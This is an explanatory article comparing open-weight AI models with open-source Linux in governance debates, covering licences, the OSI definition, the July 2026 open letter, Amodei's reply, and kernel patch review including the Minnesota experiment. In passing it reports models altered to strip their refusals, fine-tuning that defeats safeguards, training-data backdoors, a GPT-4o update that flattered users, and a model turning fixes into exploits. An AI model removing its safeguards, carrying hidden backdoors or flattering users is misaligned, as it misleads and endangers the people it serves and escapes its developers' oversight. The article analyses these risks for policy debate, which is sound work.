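# Open-source AI and open-source Linux software in governance debates: openness, safety and control

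## What it means for software or an AI model to be open

Software is open source when its source code is published under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. The best-known example is Linux, which Linus Torvalds began in 1991 and thousands of programmers have since extended. AI companies have adopted the word "open" for models that people can download and run themselves. Supporters of these models often cite Linux as evidence that openness is safe, and critics reply that a model is a different kind of thing from a program. Judging this dispute requires knowing what each side means by "open".

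### Source code, licences and forks

Source code is the text that programmers write, in a language that other programmers can read. A computer runs a translated version, the binary, which people can barely read. Someone with the source can see how a program works and alter it, but the binary alone lets them do little more than run it.

Linux is a kernel, the core of an operating system. It divides memory and processor time among programs and passes data between them and the hardware. It runs on Android phones, home routers, most of the servers behind websites and cloud services, and the fastest supercomputers.

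Copyright normally forbids copying and altering someone else's code, but a licence permits both under stated conditions. Permissive licences such as MIT require little beyond keeping the authors' notice, so a company may build the code into a closed product. Copyleft licences also require anyone who distributes a changed version to pass on its source under the same terms. *Linux kernel licensing rules*, part of the kernel's documentation, places the kernel under a copyleft licence, the GNU General Public License, version 2 only (GPL-2.0), and exempts programs that only use the kernel's services. A phone maker that ships an altered kernel must therefore make the altered source available to its customers, but the kernel's licence places no such requirement on developers of apps for that phone.

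Anyone who dislikes a project's direction may copy the code and develop it separately, which programmers call forking. But nobody has a right to get a change into the original. The project's maintainers, who each have authority over all or part of it, decide which changes to accept.

### What a model release can contain

Developers of an AI model write code that trains it on a huge body of text or images. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the data well, so developers do not write the model's behaviour line by line. A release can include the weights, the training code, the simpler code that runs the model, the training data, and documentation of how the developer built and tested it. To use the model, people need only the weights and the code that runs them.

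The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998, contrasts AI with Linux in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. Humans wrote the Linux kernel, other humans can read it, and anyone can rebuild the same binary from the source. Large language models often behave unpredictably, and even their creators struggle to repeat a training run. Rebuilding a model also costs far more. A laptop can rebuild the kernel, while the computing needed to train Meta's Llama 2 models cost around $6 million, according to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). People who want a different model hardly ever retrain one. They usually fine-tune it, which means training the finished weights further on new data. They can do this with the weights alone, but the weights are not enough to explain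 the model.

Kapoor and colleagues list five ways in which models with downloadable weights differ from closed ones:

- More people can use them.
- Users can alter them more freely.
- Users can run them on their own machines, without sending sensitive data to anyone.
- The developer cannot withdraw copies once they are out.
- The developer cannot see what people do with them.

A hospital may want such a model for the third reason, and a critic may fear it for the last two. Anyone free to alter a model can also remove its safeguards. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, for "abliterated", a term for models altered to remove their tendency to refuse requests, and found more than 8,000. The same article reports the July 2026 letter in which more than 70 companies urged policymakers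 not to prohibit open weights.

Nobody can recall published software or model weights, and old kernels with known security holes stay online permanently. But people running servers want the repaired version, while someone using a model to do harm wants the unrepaired one and already has it.

### From closed to open

In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, approved a shared vocabulary for the steps between a closed model and a fully open one. OSI helped to draft it. The ministers' four labels, with closed models added at the bottom, give this scale:

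| Degree | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Answers through the developer's own service | Anthropic's Claude |
| Weights available | Weights, under a licence with the developer's own restrictions | Meta's Llama 4 |
| Open weights | Weights, under a standard open-source licence | OpenAI's gpt-oss, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, Zhipu's GLM-5 |
| Open source AI | Weights, code and a full account of the data, some of which the developer may hold back | No well-known current model |
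| Open source AI with open data | All of that and the training data | OLMo, from the research institute AI2 |

Many people use "open-weight" more loosely, for any model they can download, whatever the licence, as TechTarget's *A legal minefield* points out. Llama counts on that usage. TechTarget also reports a May 2026 survey of 68 models by Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk. Of these, 28 were closed, 20 were "weights available" and 20 were "open weights"; none reached either of the two highest degrees of openness. By September, RedMonk was tracking 96 models, 51% of them open to some degree, according to its *Open Weight Models* (2026). Debates about "open-source AI" are therefore nearly always about models whose data and training code stay private.

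Open-source licences grant permission under copyright, but no court has settled whether copyright covers model weights. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports Linux and many other projects, told TechTarget that a weights file is basically data, with no copyrightable work in it. If he is right, a copyleft condition on weights may not bind anyone. Companies that object to distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, generally allege a breach of their terms of service rather than copyright infringement, and RedMonk attributes this to the same doubt. The Linux Foundation addresses the uncertainty with OpenMDW 1.1, a permissive licence from May 2026 that grants copyright, patent, database and trade-secret rights together, so that users are covered whichever of them applies.

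### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition on 28 October 2024. It begins with four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To make these freedoms usable, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and "data information". This information must be detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". It covers where all the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, and lists any data that others can download or buy. As in software, the terms of release may be copyleft.

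The text of the Open Source Initiative's (OSI) definition of open-source AI does not require developers to publish their training data. In its accompanying answers, however, OSI says developers must release any data they can lawfully reshare. A description is enough for other data. In OSI's example, a hospital that cannot share patient records describes them in enough detail for another hospital to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients.

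Many in the open-source world thought this too weak. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the Linux company Red Hat, told TechTarget that there are still strong arguments for treating training data as the AI counterpart of source code. OSI replies that people who modify a trained model work from its weights and code, and that requiring raw data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Copyright law also makes such a requirement difficult, because European rules let developers train on protected text but not redistribute it, according to an All Things Open article defending the definition.

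OSI's reply is convincing about modifying a model but much less convincing about studying one. Kapoor and colleagues note, for example, that researchers with only the weights cannot trace a model's biases back to its data or check whether test questions appeared in training. A description of the data helps only partly with either task. The definition includes the freedom to study a model as well as to modify it, so the critics' objection has merit.

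The opposite complaint, that the definition is too strict, comes mostly from companies that publish weights but not their data. Clubic's *Open source ou open weights* lists Meta among the organisations that took part in drafting it. A year later Bruce Perens, who wrote the original definition of open-source software, told FOSS Force (2025) that most AI vendors had not accepted OSI's authority, and named Meta as the most glaring case. Perens also dislikes the AI definition, as does Amanda Brock, who heads the British advocacy group OpenUK. She would keep the existing definitions for software and data and write a new one only for what falls between them.

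Llama's licence terms keep it from qualifying as open source, regardless of whether Meta shares the training data. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s Llama 2 license falls short of open source definition* (2023) explained that the Llama 2 licence forbids using the model to train other language models and requires a special licence for services with more than 700 million monthly users. Meta also attached a policy that rules out certain uses. The Open Source Initiative's (OSI) older rules for software bar discrimination against particular users and limits on fields of activity, so the OSI could reject the Llama 3 licences in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* without relying on its AI definition. It added that the newer licences exclude people in the European Union.

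An open-source licence cannot forbid any use, so it cannot include a safety clause against building weapons, just as it cannot include Meta's commercial limit. OSI treats responsible use as a separate discussion, for governments among others. Developers may give up little by dropping such clauses. Kapoor and colleagues observe that restrictions on downloaded weights are hard to enforce and easy for malicious users to ignore.

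Version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition is still the reference text. In June 2026 the Open Source Initiative (2026) announced a two-year fellowship with Duke University to study the models released since that version appeared. The G7 vocabulary draws broadly on the definition but is stricter in one respect, since developers may withhold data only where publishing it is legally or technically impossible. European law applies its own test. OSI does not certify models, so any claim that a model complies with the definition is someone's assessment. In 2024 OSI volunteers judged that OLMo and Pythia, a research model from the nonprofit EleutherAI, met the definition, and that Llama 2 and xAI's Grok did not.

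### Many eyes, and whose

The argument that openness improves safety is older than any of these models. Its best-known statement is in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, the programmer Eric Raymond's essay on why Linux worked as well as it did: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". In the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, Raymond makes a narrower claim, that with enough testers and co-developers, somebody will quickly pin down almost every problem and the fix will be obvious to someone. He reasoned that each user strains a program in a different way, and that people can hunt for bugs in parallel without much coordination. He also printed a correction from Torvalds, who said that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it, and that finding it is harder.

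Linus's law, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," is a claim about debugging by volunteers who use a program and want it to work. It does not mean that anyone has read a given file, and it does not account for people who find a flaw and keep quiet about it. It also applies only partly to AI. Outsiders with the weights can test a model and find failures, which Torvalds considered the hardest step. The next step requires someone to look inside the model and see the fault, but a weights file contains nothing like a line of code to correct.

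The second argument comes from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs set out six principles for military ciphers. The second principle, as translated in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), is that the system "must not require secrecy and can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble". Only the key should be secret, because a key is small and easy to replace. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened the principle to "the enemy knows the system".

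Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should assume that the design of their system will become public. People often cite the principle in favour of publication, although it does not require designers to publish. By this standard, a model that is safe only while its weights stay secret is poorly designed, because theft would make it unsafe. But a cipher remains secure after publication because its key is still secret, and a developer who publishes a model's weights usually keeps nothing secret that would protect the model in the same way.

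Attackers can read published code too, and they may learn most from the fixes. A fix normally appears in an open project's public code before the update reaches users, so anyone who looks can see where the hole was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a test of October 2026 in which an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before the fixes had shipped. This is consistent with Raymond's claim, since somebody had found and fixed those bugs, but it means that even a shallow bug can hurt people if the fix is slow to reach them.

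### Marginal risk

Both sides can point to real harms and real benefits, so much of the policy debate has moved to a comparative question: how much worse does a release make things? Kapoor and colleagues call this the marginal risk. They define it as the extent to which open models increase society's risk from deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or existing technologies, such as web search, already allow. Their method has six steps:

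1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of that harm happens without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Show evidence of what open models add.
5. Ask how hard the addition would be to defend against.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals in one country commit 1,000 successful voice-cloning frauds a year. A developer then publishes the weights of a better voice model, and the total rises to 1,150 the next year. Criminals used the new model in 400 of those frauds, but 250 of the 400 would have happened anyway with older tools, so the marginal harm is 150 frauds. If the developer had instead kept the weights and offered the model through a monitored service, the total would have been 1,060, so publishing the weights added 90 frauds compared with that alternative.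 The figure of 150 is relevant to a regulator deciding whether the public should have the model in any form, and the figure of 90 to one deciding only whether the weights should be published.

The estimate also has to account for defences. Suppose banks introduce call-back checks that stop one fraud in ten, and would have done so even without the release. The total would then be 1,035 with the release and 900 without it, so the release would account for 135 frauds, even though the total is only 35 above the old level.

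The choice of baseline can also hide a trend. If ten successive releases each increased fraud by 5% over the previous level, each increase would look modest, but together they would take 1,000 frauds to about 1,629. Kapoor and colleagues themselves note that the framework does not weigh benefits against harms and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

When they applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six of the analyses incomplete, though not necessarily wrong. They also analyzed two threats themselves. They judged the marginal risk of sexual images made without consent to be considerable, because anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a specific person, and the models ran on ordinary phones and laptops. In February 2024, they judged the marginal risk from automated discovery of software flaws to be low, because they had seen no evidence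 that malicious users had managed it with open models and they assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools. The Firefox result comes from a researchers' test, not a recorded crime, but it is the kind of evidence that was missing in 2024, and anyone who relies on that second judgment today would have to redo the fourth and fifth steps.

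## The July 2026 open letter and the argument from open-source software

On 24 July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia and 24 other organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a three-page letter asking US policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open-weight models. The letter is a prominent statement of the claim that open-source software proved that openness is safe. The first signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation.

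A Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, prompted the letter. Moonshot AI released it on 16 July, according to Lichtenberg's *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and that the Trump administration was considering action against Chinese developers. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning Washington about powerful open-weight models.

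OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but joined over the following weekend, as did SpaceX, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August and credited Microsoft with shepherding the letter. Microsoft has since closed the list at more than 270. The later signatories endorsed the same argument as the first 25, since the text in Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is essentially unchanged. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did not sign.

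OpenAI's signature is compatible with its earlier warnings, since a company could sign the letter and still favour fairly strict rules. OpenAI's spokesperson had told Axios that progress in Chinese open models was not an argument against openness, but did show the need for a national system to evaluate new models quickly.

### What the signatories argued

The signatories begin with the programmers who, in the 1980s, rejected the belief that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. Open-source software now supports most of the internet, and the US military and federal agencies depend on it. The signatories believe that the United States faces a similar choice over AI, and they make five claims about open weights:

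1. Startups, universities and public bodies can build on a downloaded model without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task.
2. When many organisations can run and adapt capable models, companies compete harder at every level, from chips to applications, which lowers costs and spreads the gains.
3. Customers who hold the weights control their own data, adapt the model to their needs and avoid dependence on a single supplier.
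4. Attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks.
5. Closed models can also fail, sometimes in ways outsiders cannot detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Open models let many people look for weaknesses and develop safeguards, just as open-source software showed that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity".

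The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of the weights on release and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They propose giving startups and researchers more computing power, funding shared datasets and evaluation tools, and aiming any protections at demonstrated harms. They also defend distillation as a widely used technique and want targeted laws against unlawful extraction from closed models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) points out that the passage on distillation is the only one not about open weights.

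The first three claims could all be true even if open weights made the world less safe. The fourth concerns safety, and the programmer antirez, who created the database Redis, offers some support for it. He argues that open-source maintainers outside the restricted programmes for cyber models miss bugs they could otherwise find, while determined attackers will get such tools anyway. But the signatories count only what defenders gain. Attackers can download the same weights, and CyberScoop's *Microsoft, tech companies throw weight behind spread of open-source AI* reports experts' warnings that low-level criminals, who previously lacked the skill for serious attacks, would be among those who benefit most.

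In the fifth claim, the signatories make the comparison with software cautiously, writing that transparency "can be" more secure and that AI safety "may" depend on it. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), published three days later, states more boldly that transparency has "repeatedly proven more secure than obscurity". It also cites estimates that between 76% and 99% of commercial codebases contain open-source components, but those figures measure how heavily companies rely on open code, not whether it has fewer security flaws. The foundation accepts that openness alone does not guarantee trust, and that AI still needs testing, safeguards and human oversight.

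### Openness and the concentration of power

The claims about competition and customer control also support a political argument that does not depend on models resembling Linux. If a handful of companies control the most capable AI, they and the governments that can give them orders decide who may use it and for what. Someone with a copy of the weights can use the model without anyone's permission. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, whose writer is neutral on restricting open weights, calls them the only way an AI can truly be its user's property and suggests that without them people could become the "corporate serfs" of AI companies.

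In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not practically enforce a nationality rule on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide, according to The Next Web. They stayed offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Users of these closed models depended on Anthropic for access, whereas an order to the developer could not have switched off a model they had already downloaded.

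Openness may still leave most of the power with those who already hold it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites Widder and colleagues' argument that nominally open systems are often closed in substance, and that openness alone does not reduce the concentration of power. It concludes that communities would also have to govern the data, computing power and documentation behind a model. People who download a model are not bound by its supplier's later decisions, but few organisations can afford to train its successor, so users still depend on some company being willing to publish the next one.

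The concentration-of-power argument describes a benefit of open models in general. Regulators deciding on a particular release would have to weigh that benefit against what that model could help people do.

### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post called *Our position on open-weights models*. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

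His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or repression. He argues that this danger does not depend on whether the weights are published, because the worst model might be one trained in secret for an army. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems and act against their developers' intentions. Open weights may increase this second risk, since developers can hardly monitor or restrict them and cannot withdraw them. But banning American businesses from using them would not help, because the people who would misuse them are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses.

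He supports three other measures:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling.
- It should deter industrial-scale distillation, which he says can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier despite their shortage of chips.
- Developers of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to put them through safety tests before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

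Amodei agrees with the signatories about access, customer control and, for at least some uses, competition. He rejects the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. He gives an example from biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for Covid-19 vaccines.

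The signatories never wrote "necessarily", so Amodei is answering a stronger claim than theirs. But his example does show a gap in their fourth claim. Defenders with the same model as an attacker might design a vaccine sooner, but they would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it. He offers the example as a worry rather than a finding, and wants tests to settle the question.

An Astral Codex Ten essay is less pessimistic. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of non-state attacks is zero. The essay predicts that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would frighten governments into action before a catastrophic one. It includes the caveat that attempts are rare and AI progress is fast, so the small attack might never come first. The essay does not address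 the fact that a ban imposed after the first attack would stop new releases but leave every downloaded copy in place.

Amodei does not specify which test results should block a release, and his position on bans depends heavily on that. If a closed model fails, its developer can add filters and watch for suspicious accounts, but developers of open models cannot rely on either measure. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes that they also test modified versions that others could make, including by malicious fine-tuning, and finds that current safeguards typically fail under such tampering. According to Astral Codex Ten, the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If regulators blocked every open model with such abilities, mandatory testing would in practice prohibit the most capable ones.

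### Commercial interests on both sides

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and until recently President Trump's AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it uses fear of AI to obtain rules that only it can easily meet, which would shut out startups and open models. He was still making the charge in August (Fortune, 2026). Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, similarly argues in Hindustan Times' *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley* that the company's warnings scare the public and that this fear helps it get favourable regulation.

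Anthropic has a business to protect. Axios put its valuation at $965 billion in May and reported that it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The Next Web notes that the White House has also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but says this was never his goal. His policies fit that answer reasonably well, since he opposes the ban and his testing rule would cover Anthropic's own models. According to Axios, the company also backed a version of a Massachusetts bill that would have required independent tests every six months, which was stricter than the version OpenAI endorsed. Even so, a large company can afford testing more easily than a small one, and the exemption for less capable models would not help a small company that wanted to publish a very capable one.

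The Next Web also accuses Anthropic of inconsistency. When the government restricted Fable 5 in June, Anthropic objected that other companies' models already offered the same capability. Supporters of open weights make much the same argument about a ban on Chinese models. But Anthropic was asking to keep selling access to a model it controlled, and had never proposed to publish the weights.

The signatories have commercial interests too. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) explains that companies commonly give a model away because a free product can raise demand for what they sell alongside it. Yoav Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, observes that Nvidia, which sells chips, benefits when many organisations train and run models and none is strong enough to design its own chips. 吕's article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*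 (2026), reports that Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion on open-weight models over five years. It also argues that Meta's free models undercut its rivals' subscriptions, and that venture funds need cheap models because most startups cannot afford to train their own. Tom's Hardware found that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, although Microsoft is OpenAI's largest shareholder.

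Amodei's proposals would also cost Nvidia money. Mint's *Anthropic versus Nvidia differ on how to contain Chinese AI* notes that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has described China as a potential $50 billion market for its chips. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, acknowledges that his academic research depends on open models. Few of the parties are disinterested, so the comparison between software and models has to rest on technical evidence.

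### Source code and weights compared

*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at ETH Zurich, reviews that evidence for language models whose developers publish everything, including the training data. If the comparison with software fails for these models, it will be even weaker for the usual open-weight model, which is released without its training data.

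A reviewer can trace a program's behaviour to particular lines of code, but cannot trace a model's behaviour to particular weights in the same way. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) therefore compares an open-weight model to proprietary desktop software, which people can install but not read. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) goes too far in claiming that outsiders with only the weights can do no more than observe outputs, because they can also measure a model's internal activity and retrain it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) credits the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier. The letter's signatories are right that open weights help outsiders find failures, but ruling out a hidden fault is much harder. A few poisoned documents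 in the training data can be enough to create a backdoor, and Zingg and colleagues conclude that users would struggle to find the backdoor even with all the training data.

A model is harder to repair than a program because its weights contain no faulty line to correct. Developers can fine-tune a model to refuse certain requests or try to make it "unlearn" a subject, but Zingg and colleagues report that neither method is robust and that a lasting repair would probably require expensive retraining. An attacker with the weights can also undo the repair.

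Fixes also have to reach existing copies. If a model writes insecure code or gives bad medical advice, its users will want the repaired version, just as people running Linux servers want theirs. The old weights are therefore risky mainly to people who have not updated.

A model that helps people attack others is more like an old copy of Metasploit, an open-source hacking tool that both security testers and criminals use. Its owner has no reason to give it up, but each attack in it becomes less useful as other people fix the flaw it exploits. An old model used for hacking should also become less useful to a degree, although it can search for new flaws. Human bodies can't be patched like software, so an old model that could help make a virus would stay dangerous until governments had built defences such as vaccines or tighter controls on materials.

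*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warned that a model release has no "undo" function. The same is true of a Linux release, whereas a developer can reverse changes to a service it runs. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Irreversibility matters more for a model than for a program because the developer cannot count on a later fix to limit the harm. Irreversibility also protects users from a shutdown like the one in June.

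Outsiders can rebuild a program from its source code to check that they received what the developer described. Even a model's creators struggle to repeat a training run, so researchers are developing other ways to verify how a model was trained. According to Zingg and colleagues, these methods work on models with about a billion weights but are not yet efficient enough for frontier models. Tom's Hardware reports that Huang has called claims of backdoors in Chinese models a misconception. People who download those models can search for backdoors but cannot yet prove that there are none.

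The two cases also differ in cost. Artzi points out that open-source software runs largely on contributed labour, whereas training a model also requires expensive hardware and energy. Programmers can fork an abandoned project and continue the work themselves. Users of an abandoned model can fine-tune the last version, but a more capable successor needs a sponsor with a great deal of computing power. Careful review of software also costs money. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites, through which companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly find and fix flaws in critical open-source software. Independent testing of models requires computing power as well as skilled people, which is partly why the letter's signatories want public money for it.

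Researchers could settle much of this by experiment or by tracking what happens after releases:

| Question | Evidence for the comparison with software | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders find faults? | Teams with the weights reliably find backdoors that researchers have planted | They do no better than teams that can only question the model |
| Can anyone fix a fault at its source? | Cheap repairs survive determined fine-tuning | Attackers keep undoing them at little cost |
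| Do fixes reach existing copies? | Most users switch to repaired weights, and old copies become less useful for attacks | Old copies remain popular and useful for causing harm |
| Can anyone limit a release afterwards? | Misuse falls sharply once major sites remove a model | Other sites quickly replace the lost downloads |
| Can outsiders rebuild it? | An independent group verifies the training of a frontier-sized model | Verification works only for small models |
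| Who pays for review? | Funding outlasts the developer's commercial interest in the model | Review stops when the developer moves on |
| Do defenders gain more than attackers? | After a capable release, defenders fix flaws faster than attackers exploit them | Successful attacks rise beyond what closed models and older tools would explain |

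## How the Linux kernel decides what code to accept, and the University of Minnesota experiment

Much of the Linux kernel's protection comes from the small group of maintainers who control changes to the official version. People who cite Linux as proof that openness is safe usually mean something else, that anyone can read its code. In 2020 two researchers at the University of Minnesota tested the maintainers by sending them flawed code under false names. Their sample was tiny, but the audit that followed and several studies of old bugs give a fair idea of what review catches.

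### From a stranger's email to a release

Suppose a student finds that a Wi-Fi driver wastes memory each time it reconnects. She writes a patch, which is a text file that explains the problem and lists the lines to remove and add. She emails it to the driver's maintainer and to a public mailing list, where anyone can read it and reply. The Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* describes the expected form. Maintainers also insist that each patch solve a single problem. *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* (2018) traces this rule through their mailing-list discussions. The student needs no employer or invitation, and nobody checks who she is.

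Below the explanation she adds a line beginning "Signed-off-by", with her name and email address. This means she accepts the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that she wrote the code or otherwise has the right to submit it under the kernel's licence, and that her contribution will stay on the public record. Torvalds introduced this requirement in 2004, while the company SCO was claiming in court that Linux contained its code. The sign-off covers copyright, not whether the code works, and maintainers take her word for it. Each maintainer who passes the patch on adds a sign-off too, so the final record lists everyone who handled it.

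The maintainer then reviews the patch. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes maintainers as gatekeepers, each responsible for a subsystem such as memory management or a family of drivers. Other developers can comment and add lines of their own, such as "Reviewed-by", which means that someone has examined the patch and thinks it sound, "Tested-by", that someone has run it, and "Acked-by", that a person responsible for the affected code has no objection. The student may have to send several versions before everyone is satisfied. The workload is large. *Learning From Developers* (2026) counts 386,535 messages about memory management alone between 2015 and November 2025.

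Reviewers mostly read the code, while automated systems compile it and run tests. Few reviewers own the device that a given driver controls, so they often have to take the author's word that a patch works. The automated tests have a similar limit. *SoK* (Bai, She and colleagues, 2026) studied 6,946 repaired bugs that Google's automatic kernel tester, syzbot, had found. About 16% of the repairs changed driver or sound code, and syzbot could check those only on emulated devices.

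Once satisfied, the maintainer adds the patch to a personal copy of the kernel, called a tree. An integration tree, linux-next, combines the maintainers' trees every working day, which exposes changes that conflict or fail to build together. This step relies on each maintainer's judgment that the changes should be accepted.

Every nine or ten weeks Torvalds opens a two-week merge window, during which maintainers ask him to pull their accumulated changes into the official tree. He has the last word on every change but cannot read them all closely. Between June 2005 and the release of version 4.8 in 2016, 616,291 changes, about 150 a day, went into the kernel from 20,591 developers. He therefore relies on maintainers whose judgement he has learned to trust. After the window closes, volunteers and companies test weekly release candidates for about seven weeks, and Torvalds accepts little except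 fixes until the release.

Most users run older versions of the kernel. Greg Kroah-Hartman and Sasha Levin maintain the stable branches, which are earlier releases that still receive fixes but no new features. They normally take a fix only after it has reached Torvalds's tree, and they have to trust that a fix written for new code also suits the old code. Bai and colleagues describe a three-line fix that developers applied to seven stable branches.

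A phone maker still has to adopt the repaired branch. *Aftershock* (2026) describes a vulnerability for which a repaired branch was available on 1 July 2026. Google's Pixel 10 still lacked the fix on 15 September, although Google had updated the phone's kernel twice in between.

Google and the student may change their own copies of the kernel without asking Torvalds, but neither can add code to the official tree unless someone in the chain accepts it. The process therefore depends on the people in the chain being trustworthy. In 2024, a maintainer of another project, xz Utils, turned out to be an attacker.

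### The backdoor attempt of 2003

Someone once tried to bypass the approval chain. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, describes the attempt in Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013). Kernel developers then kept the master copy of the code in BitKeeper, a system that recorded the approval of every change. Some developers disliked BitKeeper, so the project kept a second copy in another system, CVS. On 5 November 2003 Larry McVoy, whose company made BitKeeper, noticed a change in the CVS copy with no link to any approval. Nobody had approved it, and it was not in the master copy.

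The change looked like a routine check, but it would have given an ordinary program full control of the machine. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Back-Door Hack Attempt Discovered* reported that the intruder had put a well-known developer's name on the change, and that the scripts that copied code from BitKeeper to CVS had detected a mismatch between the two. According to LWN (2003), a news site for Linux developers, Torvalds thought it significant that the intruder had attacked the CVS copy rather than the BitKeeper master. Nobody identified the intruder.

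McVoy's clue was a missing record, and the discovery did not depend on anyone reading the code and seeing that it was malicious. A closed project with two copies of its code and an approval log could have caught the change in the same way. A reader commenting on LWN's piece nonetheless counted BitKeeper's engineers among the many eyes that protect open code. The episode is good evidence for keeping records, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the intruder had emailed the change to a maintainer with a plausible description.

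### The Minnesota experiment

Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, of the University of Minnesota, asked whether an attacker could get a vulnerability into open-source software by hiding it in a small, apparently useful fix, which they called a "hypocrite commit". In their *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, they say they prepared three patches for the kernel. Each dealt with a real minor bug but would also have introduced a vulnerability. They planned to warn the maintainers before anyone could merge the code, and they say the patches never went beyond email.

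The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of kernel developers, later listed five patches sent between 4 and 21 August 2020 from two accounts under false names. Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* quotes an LWN article that describes them. One was an ordinary fix that a researcher had sent from the wrong account. Another was meant to introduce a bug but was actually valid. The other three contained real flaws. Maintainers accepted none of those three, although they did not always object to the flaw itself.

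Wu and Lu nevertheless concluded that a malicious contributor could in practice introduce vulnerabilities of this kind. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading academic conference, accepted their paper for 2021.

Security researchers who learned of the paper on Twitter wrote to the conference's chairs. In their letter, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, they objected that Wu and Lu appeared to have used the developers as human subjects in an experiment. René Mayrhofer says he was one of four researchers who raised the matter. In the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), he argued that wasted time counts as harm and that researchers cannot judge the ethics of their own experiments. Theodore Ts'o, a kernel developer, wrote in the same comments that the university still denied having done human-subjects research.

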